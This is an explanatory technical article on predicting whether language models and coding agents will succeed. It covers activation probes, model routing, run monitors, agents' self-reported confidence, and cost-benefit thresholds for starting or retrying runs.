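A language model processes a prompt in layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of a few thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. A token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only activations at the end of the prompt can reflect the whole question. In a chat model, the last few tokens are usually formatting that closes the user's message and opens the reply.

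Building a linear probe takes four steps:

1. Have the model attempt several hundred or several thousand questions with known answers, and label each question 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.
2. Give the model each question again, stop before it writes anything, and save the activation $h$ at one layer and one of the last tokens.
3. Fit a weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum predicts the label.
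4. For a new question, save the activation at the same place and calculate the probability of success, $\sigma(w^\top h)$.

The third step is a regularised logistic regression, which finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$-\sum_j \left[\, y_j \ln \sigma(w^\top h_j) + (1-y_j)\ln\!\big(1-\sigma(w^\top h_j)\big) \right] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is the log loss on the past questions, and the last term penalizes large weights in the same way as ridge regression. If an activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 0.5 and 0.3, their weighted sum would be 0.7 and the estimated chance of success would be 67%.

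*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, by Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, uses this recipe. The team tried every layer, several of the last tokens and eight values of $\alpha$, and kept the combination that did best on held-out questions. They then recalibrated the probabilities with Platt scaling. The trained probe needs only one pass over the prompt to make an estimate, which takes far less compute than generating a long answer.

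A probe requires access to the model's activations, which users of closed models normally don't have. It also requires labelled attempts by the same model. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, trained an estimator on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, where its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.50, no better than guessing. This is unsurprising because the same position in two models' activations can represent unrelated things.

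It may be possible to predict a model's success without access to its activations. Zhao, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, in *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction*, used the activations of one open model, s1.1-32B, to decide which of several models should answer a maths problem. Somebody using a closed model could similarly train a probe on an open model's activations, with labels from the closed model's attempts. The probe could learn which questions the closed model tends to fail, but it would have no access to the closed model's own computations.

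### How well probes predict success on single questions

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested seven open models from 2024 and 2025, with 1.5 billion to about 20 billion parameters. The questions came from four sets of maths problems, from school exercises (GSM8K) to difficult competitions (AIME), and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. In most of the maths experiments, the model answered each question five times and was counted as succeeding if its most common answer was correct.

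On 5,000 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUROC of 0.845. A formula based on which words the question contains got 0.761, and one based only on the question's length got 0.68. The gaps were similar for most of the other models on maths. The exception was the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose probe did worse than the length formula when the model answered only once (0.68 against 0.73, averaged over three sets).

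On LiveCodeBench, the model counted as successful if any of its five programs passed the tests. The probes for two small coding models reached 0.90 and 0.91, but a predictor that used only the words in the question reached about 0.85. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar probe for Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark. Its AUROC was still 0.842 after everything that a linear formula could predict from the prompt's length was removed, compared with 0.657 for length alone. That rules out length as the main explanation, but wording alone predicted success better in the first experiment than length alone did in this one.

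Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, compared their probe with a tougher baseline. The probe, a small neural network, used a model's activations from before the model wrote its first token to predict whether its step-by-step reasoning would reach the right answer. The baseline was BERT, an older language model that is good at classifying text, which they trained to make the same prediction from the question alone. They tested two models on three sets of maths problems, choosing the questions so that each model got half of them right.

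| Model | Problems | BERT's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% |

The probe beat BERT in all six comparisons, by an average of about 4 points. Each comparison used 1,000 test questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the consistent lead is decent evidence that the activations contain information BERT couldn't get from the text. Still, most of what the probe could predict could also be predicted from the text. This fits the results for P(IK), which mostly reflected general difficulty.

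### Estimating difficulty from the first hidden state

Zhu and colleagues trained their estimator on activations from the whole answer, although it needs only the question when in use. The estimator is a neural network with two layers, and its input is the activation from the model's last layer, also called the hidden state. If $s_t$ is the state after $t$ tokens of the answer and $V$ is the expected quality of the finished answer, then, leaving out a discount factor,

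$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Training pushes the estimate at the last token toward the answer's grade, and the estimate at every earlier token toward the estimate at the next token. This carries information about the grade back to $s_0$, the state before the answer begins. Each answer provides a training example at every token, whereas an ordinary probe gets one example per question.

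The team tested two models that accept both images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, on six sets of questions. A question counted as easy if the model answered it correctly in all three attempts. The AUROC for separating easy from hard questions ranged from 0.67 on GSM8K to 0.94 on MMBench, a set of questions about images. When the team asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge the difficulty itself, its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52.

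That comparison favours the estimator, since it learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had none. But labels alone don't explain the estimator's lead, because the team also compared it with two versions of a method that fine-tunes a model to judge difficulty, and neither scored above 0.80 on any of the six sets.

The estimates were at least as good for larger models. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.90 for a model with 3 billion parameters to 0.95 for one with 72 billion.

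Accuracy on unfamiliar questions was uneven. An estimator trained on ScienceQA reached 0.89 on MMBench, not far below the 0.94 from training on MMBench itself, but one trained on StrategyQA reached only 0.66 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.81 from training on CommonsenseQA. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that transfer between two datasets can also depend on which one the probe is trained on. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, set to reason at length. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.69 on GSM8K, the same as one trained on GSM8K, but a probe trained on GSM8K scored only 0.66 on MATH, compared with 0.86 for one trained on MATH. They did not test maths-trained probes on code, which would be closer to what a user with a new kind of task needs.

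### Difficulty for people is easier to extract

One of the maths datasets in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* comes from the AMC, a competition for school students, and includes question difficulties estimated from the students' results with item response theory. The researchers trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict how hard a question is for people and the other to predict the model's own success rate on it. The table gives the rank correlation of each prediction with the true values.

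| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, words | Own success rate, probe | Own success rate, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The correlations for human difficulty were between 0.83 and 0.87, while those for the model's own success rate were between 0.40 and 0.64. Noise in the labels explains part of the gap for GPT-OSS-20B, whose success rates come from only five attempts per question, but it can't explain much of the gap for the Qwen models, which made 50. The words in the question also predicted human difficulty much better than they predicted the model's success rate, so the success rate is harder to predict from either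 the activations or the words.

*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise trained a probe successfully on human difficulty ratings for maths problems. Human difficulty is the easiest signal to extract, but a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted the model's failures better than the true human ratings did at every reasoning level. The correlation between that probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as the model reasoned for longer.

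### Why longer reasoning might weaken the probe

The paper's most quoted result is that more reasoning makes GPT-OSS-20B better at maths but harder to predict. Going from low to high reasoning raised its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% and lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. The two pairs of numbers don't cover the same questions, however. The accuracy is for MATH alone, while the AUROC is an average over MATH, GSM8K and the 30 questions of AIME 2025. The separate results look different:

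| Questions | Accuracy, low reasoning | Accuracy, high | Probe's AUROC, low | Probe's AUROC, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000) | 86.6% | 92.0% | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 90.0% | 94.4% | 0.767 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 40.0% | 93.3% | 0.731 | 0.375 |
| AMC (2,975) | 60.3% | 83.7% | 0.793 | 0.691 |

On MATH, the probe didn't get worse. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, where the model with high reasoning failed two of 30 questions. With so few failures, random guessing gives an AUROC with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the 0.375 means very little. The AMC result, which isn't part of the average, is much better evidence that longer reasoning can weaken a probe, because it is based on nearly 500 failures even at high reasoning.

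Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the activations still contain the information about success, but in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. They point to a small neural network that got an average AUROC of 0.76 at high reasoning, where the linear probe got 0.64. But all of that gain comes from the same two AIME failures. On MATH and GSM8K, the neural network did worse than the linear probe.

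They also found that GPT-OSS-20B writes more on questions that people find hard, including many that it reliably solves. This pattern became stronger at higher reasoning levels. It helps explain why the difficulty of a question for people becomes a poorer guide to whether the model will fail, but not why the model's success should be harder to predict from its activations.

A simpler possibility is that long reasoning eliminates the predictable failures. If a model that reasons only briefly fails most questions that look hard, a probe can do well by recognising hard questions. With longer reasoning, the model solves many of them, and the remaining failures may come from mistakes made during the reasoning, after the probe has made its estimate. The word-based formula also got worse on AMC, from 0.69 to 0.63, as we would expect if the remaining failures depended less on the question. Nobody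 has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, agents should be even harder to predict, because so much happens between the prompt and the result.

### Choosing a model for each question

Success estimates can save money if a cheap model can handle some of the questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router, a program that chooses which model answers each question, from a pool of two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three reasoning levels. Each option $i$ has its own probe, which gives an estimated chance of success $\hat p_i$, and an average cost $\hat c_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The router picks the option with the highest value of

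$$\hat p_i - \lambda\,\hat c_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. If their chances on an easy question are 0.80 and 0.90, the scores are 0.78 and 0.70, and the cheap model gets the question. If their chances on a hard question are 0.30 and 0.85, the scores are 0.28 and 0.65, and it goes to the expensive one.

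| Method on MATH | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B for every question | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, $\lambda = 0.10$ | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, $\lambda = 0$ | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect knowledge of each model's successes | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matched the best single option at about 70% lower cost. With $\lambda = 0$ it did better than any single option, because different models solve different questions. It also beat a router based on item response theory, which sent 94% of the questions to GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning and so saved almost nothing.

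But most of the 70% saving doesn't require a probe. Using medium reasoning for every question costs 71% less than high reasoning and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy. The router was 0.7 points more accurate than medium reasoning and cost 7% more. A version of the router with $\lambda = 0.2$ was 0.3 points more accurate than medium and cost 12% less.

On GSM8K, the router did not help, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone had 94.5% accuracy at a slightly lower cost. On AIME 2025, the router matched the best option's 28 correct answers out of 30 at about a third less cost, but only with $\lambda = 0.04$. With $\lambda = 0.08$, which is still lower than the value that worked on MATH, it got 26 right. A user would have to choose $\lambda$ without seeing these results.

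The last row of the table shows how much a router could gain from better estimates of success. A router with perfect estimates would send 87% of the MATH questions to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The probe router with $\lambda = 0.10$ sent it 40%, and had lower accuracy at almost twice the cost.

### Before an agent's first action

In all of these experiments, the model answers single questions without tools or feedback, which Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. A coding agent's prompt usually contains the issue but little of the code, so the agent's activations right after it reads the prompt can't reflect what it will find in the project.

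Researchers have probed models' activations at the end of the prompt to predict decisions about tool use. The probe in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) predicts whether a question requires a tool. The probe in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) predicts with over 90% accuracy whether the model will call one, before the model does any reasoning. Both probes concern what the model should or will do next, which is much easier to predict than the outcome of a run with dozens of steps.

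The closest result to a pre-run probe is in *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which predicted failure from activations taken just after small agents had written their first action. The AUROC was 0.86 and 0.81 for two models in a text-based crafting game, but 0.59 for one of them in a simulated online shop. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) found that a coding agent's activations during a run predict how its later edits will turn out, but that most of this signal fades within about 25 steps, in runs with a median length of 52 steps.

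A pre-run probe for coding agents would also have to predict success better than the task's text alone does. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got an AUROC of only about 0.6 from the words in the issue and the name of the project, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Labelling the training tasks would be expensive, however. Ge and colleagues cite a price of $0.70 to $1 per run on SWE-bench Verified. At that price, labelling 458 tasks, the number of LiveCodeBench questions used for training, would cost about $320 to $460. Labelling 6,000, the number used from MATH, would cost $4,200 to $6,000. Each new model would need new labels.

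Silva and colleagues have published up to ten runs by each of two open models on every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Anyone with the hardware could process just the opening prompts with the same models, save the activations and test whether they predict each task's success rate from the published runs.

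## Is it better to predict first or to start the run and watch it?

A user who doubts a pre-run estimate can start the agent anyway and stop it if the run looks bad. This takes a few steps, but it lets the user, or a program called a monitor, see what the agent finds and does. In principle, a monitor can distinguish a failing run from a successful run of the same task, which no pre-run estimate can do. Monitors tested so far have mostly been unable to do this early on. They largely detect how hard the task is in the first few turns, and a user can often estimate that without starting the run.

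### How much depends on the task and how much on the run

Let $q$ be an agent's success probability on a task and $b$ its average success rate over all the tasks. The variance of the outcomes then splits into two parts:

$$b(1-b) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \overline{q(1-q)}$$

$\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is the variance between tasks, and the average of $q(1-q)$ is the variance between runs of the same task. One agent solved one of the two Django tasks in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. If those rates are exact, the total variance is 0.25, with 0.16 between tasks and 0.09 between runs, so differences between the tasks account for 64% of it.

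This share is called the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to measure how consistent agents are. The paper attributes differences between repeated runs to the model's own randomness, tool errors, slow or restricted online services, and the evaluation software's retries and time limits.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that about 70% of the variance in outcomes on LiveClawBench, a set of assistant tasks in ten domains that 17 models had attempted several times each, lay between different combinations of model and task. With a success rate of 42%, the other 30% corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.07, which is the best a perfect pre-run predictor could expect. A monitor has no such limit, because the outcome is settled by the time the run ends, but its usefulness depends on how early it can detect any of that remaining variation.

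### Within-task AUROC

Published monitors often have an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94, but researchers usually calculate it over runs of many different tasks. A monitor can therefore score well by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't tell a good run from a bad one. To separate these abilities, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate AUROC for one agent on one task at a time and then average:

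$$A_{\text{within}} = \sum_u \frac{m_u}{m}\,A_u$$

Here $u$ is a combination of agent and task, $A_u$ is the AUROC among its runs, $m_u$ is the number of ways to pair one of its successful runs with one of its failed runs, and $m$ is the total of these pairs over all combinations. Tasks on which every run ended the same way drop out, since they provide no such pairs. The ordinary, pooled AUROC is a weighted average of this within-task AUROC and the AUROC for all other pairs of runs:

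$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $w$ is the share of success–failure pairs in which the same agent attempted the same task.

On the two Django tasks, a predictor that gives every run its task's success rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Of the 100 success–failure pairs, 18 contain two runs of the same task. The predictor gives both runs the same score, so its within-task AUROC is 0.5. The other 82 pairs contain runs of different tasks, and the predictor ranks 81 of them correctly, so $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.988. Weighting each value by its share of the pairs gives the pooled AUROC, 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

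Adding tasks shrinks $w$, because the number of same-task pairs grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the total number of pairs grows with its square. In a collection with ten runs of each of 500 tasks, $w$ was 0.07%, and it was even smaller in the other three main collections. The remaining pairs compared different tasks or different models. At $w = 0.07\%$, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 without changing the other comparisons would add only about 0.0003 to the pooled AUROC. A high pooled AUROC is therefore almost no evidence of whether a monitor can recognise a failing run.

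Knowledge of the task alone can produce such high figures. On 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run by how often the same model had failed the same task in its other runs. This "oracle" had a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

Most users have no such record for a new task. A predictor given only the issue's text and the project's identity reached 0.598 on the same runs and 0.616 on runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B. Better information about difficulty can close much of the gap. On LiveClawBench, predicting from the domain and difficulty level that the benchmark's designers assigned to each task gave an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.568 from knowing only which of the 17 models was doing the task.

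### What monitors see in the first few turns

The researchers then tested several monitors on runs in progress. Their own used simple features such as the number and length of messages, error words, repetition, the variety of tools and the words in the text. They also rebuilt Automata, a published monitor that reduces a run to a sequence of activity types, and ran the released version of *EarlyEval* (2026), which predicts results early to cut the cost of benchmark tests.

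| Monitor | Agent | Time of prediction | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features | Llama 3 models | 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Simple features | Llama 3 models | 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Simple features | Llama 3 models | 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Simple features | Llama 3 models | 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Simple features | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 2 to 20 turns | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
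| Automata | Llama 3 models | 1 turn | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| EarlyEval | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Before the first action | Up to 0.72 | 0.50 |
| EarlyEval | Qwen3-Coder-480B | End of the run | Up to 0.77 | Below 0.58 |

After two to five turns, the monitors were close to chance at identifying which runs of the same task would fail. The early turns did provide some information about the tasks themselves. On Qwen3-Coder's runs, pooled AUROC rose from 0.616 using only the issue's text to at least 0.66 after a few turns. But EarlyEval, which learns from earlier runs on the same benchmark, reached up to 0.72 before the agent started, so a better pre-run predictor could provide the same kind of information without running those turns.

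Probes trained on the model's activations did no better. They covered two open models, each with ten runs per task, and used activations from after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. Their average within-task AUROC was 0.51 for both models. For one of the models, the data make a true value of about 0.55 or higher unlikely, though a weaker signal could exist. A formula based only on the number of tokens and turns so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at all four points, but was also at chance within tasks.

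Another comparison used LiveClawBench to measure how much a run adds for someone who already knows how the agent's other attempts at the task ended.

| Information | Pooled AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the agent's other runs of the task | 0.894 | 0.103 | 0.350 |
| The current run only | 0.726 | 0.211 | 0.606 |
| Both | 0.923 | 0.103 | 0.340 |

Each combination of model and task had only about three runs, so the prediction in the first row typically relies on two earlier results. Those two results predicted success far better than a description of the whole current run did. Adding that description improved the ranking slightly and did not change the Brier score.

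The signal was stronger for weaker agents. Across the 17 models, within-task AUROC tended to fall as capability rose (a correlation of −0.66), from 0.83 for the weakest model to below 0.5 for the two strongest. Weak agents may fail in more visible ways, for example by repeating a command that doesn't work, while a strong agent's failed run can look like competent work until it fails the tests. If so, monitoring will get harder as agents improve. But the models also differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause.

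These monitors mostly relied on counts and wording. A language model that reads the run and can interpret the code might detect more, and the agent itself is the obvious model to try.

### Do agents' own estimates improve as they work?

Barkan and colleagues expected that they would. They gave ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model stated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the models that they were judging the accuracy of these estimates, not whether the model solved the task. The models, which ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all date from 2025 or earlier.

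All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Only four models ranked tasks by likelihood of success significantly better at the end of the run than after their first tool call.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and later fell below where it began. The models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, which raised AUROC. Their confidence rose more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but it kept rising and eventually reversed the gain. Several recovered some of the lost accuracy when asked to reflect on the submitted patch. Most of the OpenAI models improved step by step, so working on a task can help, but a user can't assume it will. With only one run per task, the experiment can't show whether the gains came from learning about the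 task or from noticing how the run was going.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the confidence of five open models as they answered long research questions by searching the web. At the end of a run, stated confidence predicted well whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the measures based on token probabilities averaged above 0.60. The models' mean confidence at that point was 77%, but they succeeded 31% of the time.

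This is probably because these agents often change direction. In one example, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. It then combined the clues, found Francis L. Bartels, and was 85% confident at the next step. A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped below 60% would have ended this one just before it found Bartels. On one of the three sets of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run.

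Agents doing command-line tasks changed direction less often, perhaps because their earlier edits and commands constrain what they can do next. Partway through these tasks, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. That looks more useful, but the figures pool different tasks, so they may partly reflect task difficulty. They were also measured at percentages of a run's final length, which nobody knows while it is still going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that this can make a monitor look better than it is. Automata's AUROC was 0.63 a quarter of the way through a run, but 0.57 at a fixed turn by which it had seen about as much of the run.

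### Predicting that the budget will run out

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents a slightly different question, whether they could still finish within the budget. They recorded complete runs by five models in four settings: Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), question answering by search, SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. They then replayed each run, one turn at a time, to the model that produced it. At every turn, the model saw how much it had used and either gave a range for how much more it would need or declared the task impossible.

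These yes-or-no judgements are scored with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for "feasible" and one for "impossible". Each F1 score combines the share of those verdicts that were right with the share of actual cases of that type that the model correctly identified. If half the cases are feasible, a model that always says "feasible" scores 33.3%.

| Model | SWE-bench, first turn | SWE-bench, all turns | Warehouse, first turn | Warehouse, all turns |
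|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 51.1% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 37.7% | 33.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.2% | 58.2% | 42.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 43.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.6% | 35.1% | 41.0% | 60.8% |

In the warehouse setting, where exactly half the cases were feasible, both Claude models initially scored the same as if they had given one answer every time. All five models did much better once they had seen the run develop. The setting explains part of this gain, because the researchers set the targets and limits relative to how each recorded run had turned out, so little at the start could reveal whether the run would meet them. On SWE-bench, with only 64 runs per model, three models improved and two got worse.

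The models also detected failure late. On runs that failed, they still predicted "feasible" more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, stopping a run at the first "impossible" saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. Lin and colleagues report that it also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The token savings were between 42% and 91% in the warehouse and between 7% and 51% on SWE-bench. In question answering they were below 4% for four of the five models, because runs usually ended before any alarm.

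A rule that stops a run at the first alarm can stop runs early even if most alarms come late. If a model had a 10% chance of saying "impossible" at each of ten turns, independently, it would say so at least once in 65% of runs. The rule also stops runs that would have succeeded. In the warehouse, GPT-5.2 Instant raised 176 false alarms over 64 successful runs. With ten judgements per run, those alarms must have affected at least 18 of the 64, so the rule would have lowered the success rate in that setting by at least 14 points. The overall loss in success looks small because it averages in settings with few false alarms, including SWE-bench, which had none.

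Supervised training on small Sokoban puzzles raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the yes-or-no judgement from 25.5% to about 90%. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%, so the untrained model probably often failed to answer in the required form, and the real gain is closer to 40 points than 65. Estimating the remaining cost was harder. After further training by reinforcement learning, the model's ranges contained the true value 47% of the time. Similar training worked less well on SWE-bench, where accuracy reached only 29% and nearly half the answers were still in the wrong form.

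### Why early stopping can save tokens when early signals are weak

Some of these savings don't require judging the quality of the work. *BAGEN* counted a run as feasible only if it succeeded within the budget, and the model could see its own running total. An agent that is still looking for the bug after using most of its tokens will probably not finish, and predicting that is much easier than predicting whether a patch will pass hidden tests. For warehouse spending, extending the trend so far was often as accurate as the model's estimate.

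Other savings come from recognising tasks the agent can't solve. Suppose an agent always solves five of ten tasks and always fails the other five, and every run uses the same number of tokens. A monitor that recognised the hard tasks a tenth of the way through would save 90% of the tokens in failed runs, even if it couldn't tell one run of a task from another. Recognising the same tasks beforehand would save all of those tokens. Recognising hard tasks may explain the results of Ruan and colleagues, whose activation probes reduced token generation by up to 60% in a text-based crafting game while letting about 90% of successful runs finish. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspect that such probes mostly detect task difficulty. When they replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets, choosing tasks by difficulty solved more tasks than stopping runs early.

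Monitors that wait longer have more evidence to base a prediction on. The monitor in *Divergent Paths* (2026) stopped 45% of runs on a set of customer-service tasks, and its prediction was right for 84% of those. This saved 20% of all steps, so if the stopped runs would have been of average length, the monitor stopped them a little over halfway through.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor for coding agents partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. The monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. Restarting the stopped runs from scratch raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved only from 66.6% to 66.8%, while letting the new attempts reuse work from the stopped runs raised it to 71.8%. Restarting from scratch may have helped so little because the monitor also stopped some runs that would have succeeded, and because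 an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again.

The best evidence that a partial run contains usable information about that run comes from comparing several attempts at the same task. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write criteria for each task, using lessons from related tasks, and score unfinished runs against them. With the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, scoring eight runs per task after 20 steps and continuing the most promising ones solved 64.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random. Picking a successful run whenever one of the eight succeeded would have solved 76.2%, so scoring at 20 steps achieved about a third of the possible gain. Scoring after 60 steps raised the result to 67.6%.

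These scores only have to rank runs of the same task, and the ranking is still rough. In a separate training experiment with a smaller agent, the judge compared runs after 40 turns. Among pairs where one run ultimately passed the final tests and the other failed, it picked the passing run 60.9% of the time.

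## When does an estimate justify the cost of a run?

Whether to start a run depends on the estimated chance of success, the value of success, the cost of the run, and the harm a failure would do. A 20% chance of success can justify a cheap run on a valuable task, but a 90% chance may be too low if a failure would do serious damage.

### The threshold

Suppose a success is worth $V$, a run costs $C$ whether or not it succeeds, and a failure does further harm $L$, such as the time an engineer spends undoing a bad change. If the chance of success is $p$, the average gain from a run is

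$$pV - (1-p)L - C$$

Skipping the task gains nothing, so the run is worth starting when this amount is above zero, which means when

$$p > \frac{C+L}{V+L}$$

Suppose a success is worth $40, a run costs $4, and a failure does a further $6 of harm. The run is worth its cost if the estimated probability of success is above 10/46, or about 0.22. If a failure did $100 of further harm instead, the probability would have to be above 104/140, or about 0.74.

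Suppose the agent estimates its chance of success at 0.73 when the true chance is 0.15. With the first set of numbers, the estimate implies an average gain of about $23.60. The run actually brings in $6.00 on average, does $5.10 of harm and costs $4.00, for an average loss of $3.10. The overestimate causes this loss because the threshold lies between the estimate and the true chance. If the true chance were 0.40, the estimate would still be 0.33 too high, but the user would be right to start the run and would gain $8.40 on average.

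In the tests by Dan and colleagues, failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones, and longer runs cost more. The simplest way to account for this is to add the extra cost to the harm. If a successful run costs $3 and a failed one $6, the extra $3 raises the harm from $6 to $9, and the threshold is 12/49, or 0.245.

### A cheap agent or an expensive one

The same formula can compare two agents. If the cheap one has a success probability of $p_1$ and costs $C_1$, and the expensive one has $p_2$ and costs $C_2$, the expensive one is the better choice when

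$$(p_2 - p_1)(V+L) > C_2 - C_1$$

If a success is worth $40 and a failure does $6 of harm, each percentage point of success probability is worth $0.46. An agent that costs $8 instead of $1 therefore has to raise the chance of success by more than 15 points. The $8 agent is the better choice for a task where its chance of success is 60% and the cheaper agent's is 30%, but not where the chances are 90% and 80%. If both estimates are 20 points too high, the same agent is still the better choice, although the user may be better off running neither.

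A user who can reliably check the result before it does any harm can instead run the cheap agent first and the expensive one only if the cheap one fails. On the task with chances of 30% and 60%, this costs $1 plus 70% of $8, or $6.60 on average, compared with $8 for the expensive agent alone. The chance of success is at least as high. Starting with the cheap agent saves money on average whenever its chance of success is greater than its price divided by the expensive agent's price, which is one eighth here.

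### Retries on a mixed set of tasks

If an agent has a success probability $p$ on a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

This formula is correct when $p$ is the probability of success on a single task, but it can be badly wrong when $p$ is an average over many tasks. Suppose an agent always solves half of a set of tasks and never solves the other half. Its average is 0.5, so the formula gives a 75% success rate with two attempts. The true rate is still 50%, because every task that fails the first time will fail again.

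Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, works through a milder case, in which half the tasks have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. Of the tasks that fail the first time, 90% are hard ones, so a second attempt succeeds only 18% of the time. Two attempts therefore solve 59% of the tasks. In general, if the tasks still unsolved have an average success probability $\mu$ and a variance $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, the average after another failure is

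$$\mu' = \mu - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{1-\mu}$$

In this example, that is 0.5 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.18. In the all-or-nothing example the variance is 0.25, and the average falls to zero.

Huang measured the effect using recorded runs in which GPT-5, in the OpenHands scaffold, attempted each SWE-bench Verified task four times. He replayed each task's runs in every possible order, stopping at the first success.

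| Attempts allowed | Solved, by the formula | Actually solved | Cost per additional task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 59.7% | $0.70 |
| 2 | 83.8% | 66.1% | $3.02 |
| 3 | 93.5% | 68.5% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 97.4% | 70.0% | $10.14 |

If a failed attempt does no further harm, another one is worth allowing when a success is worth more than the figure in the last column. Someone who values a success at $5 should stop after two attempts, and someone who values it at $40 should allow all four. The average cost per solved task is a poor guide to when to stop, because it combines many cheap early successes with a few expensive later ones. With four attempts, the average is only $1.32.

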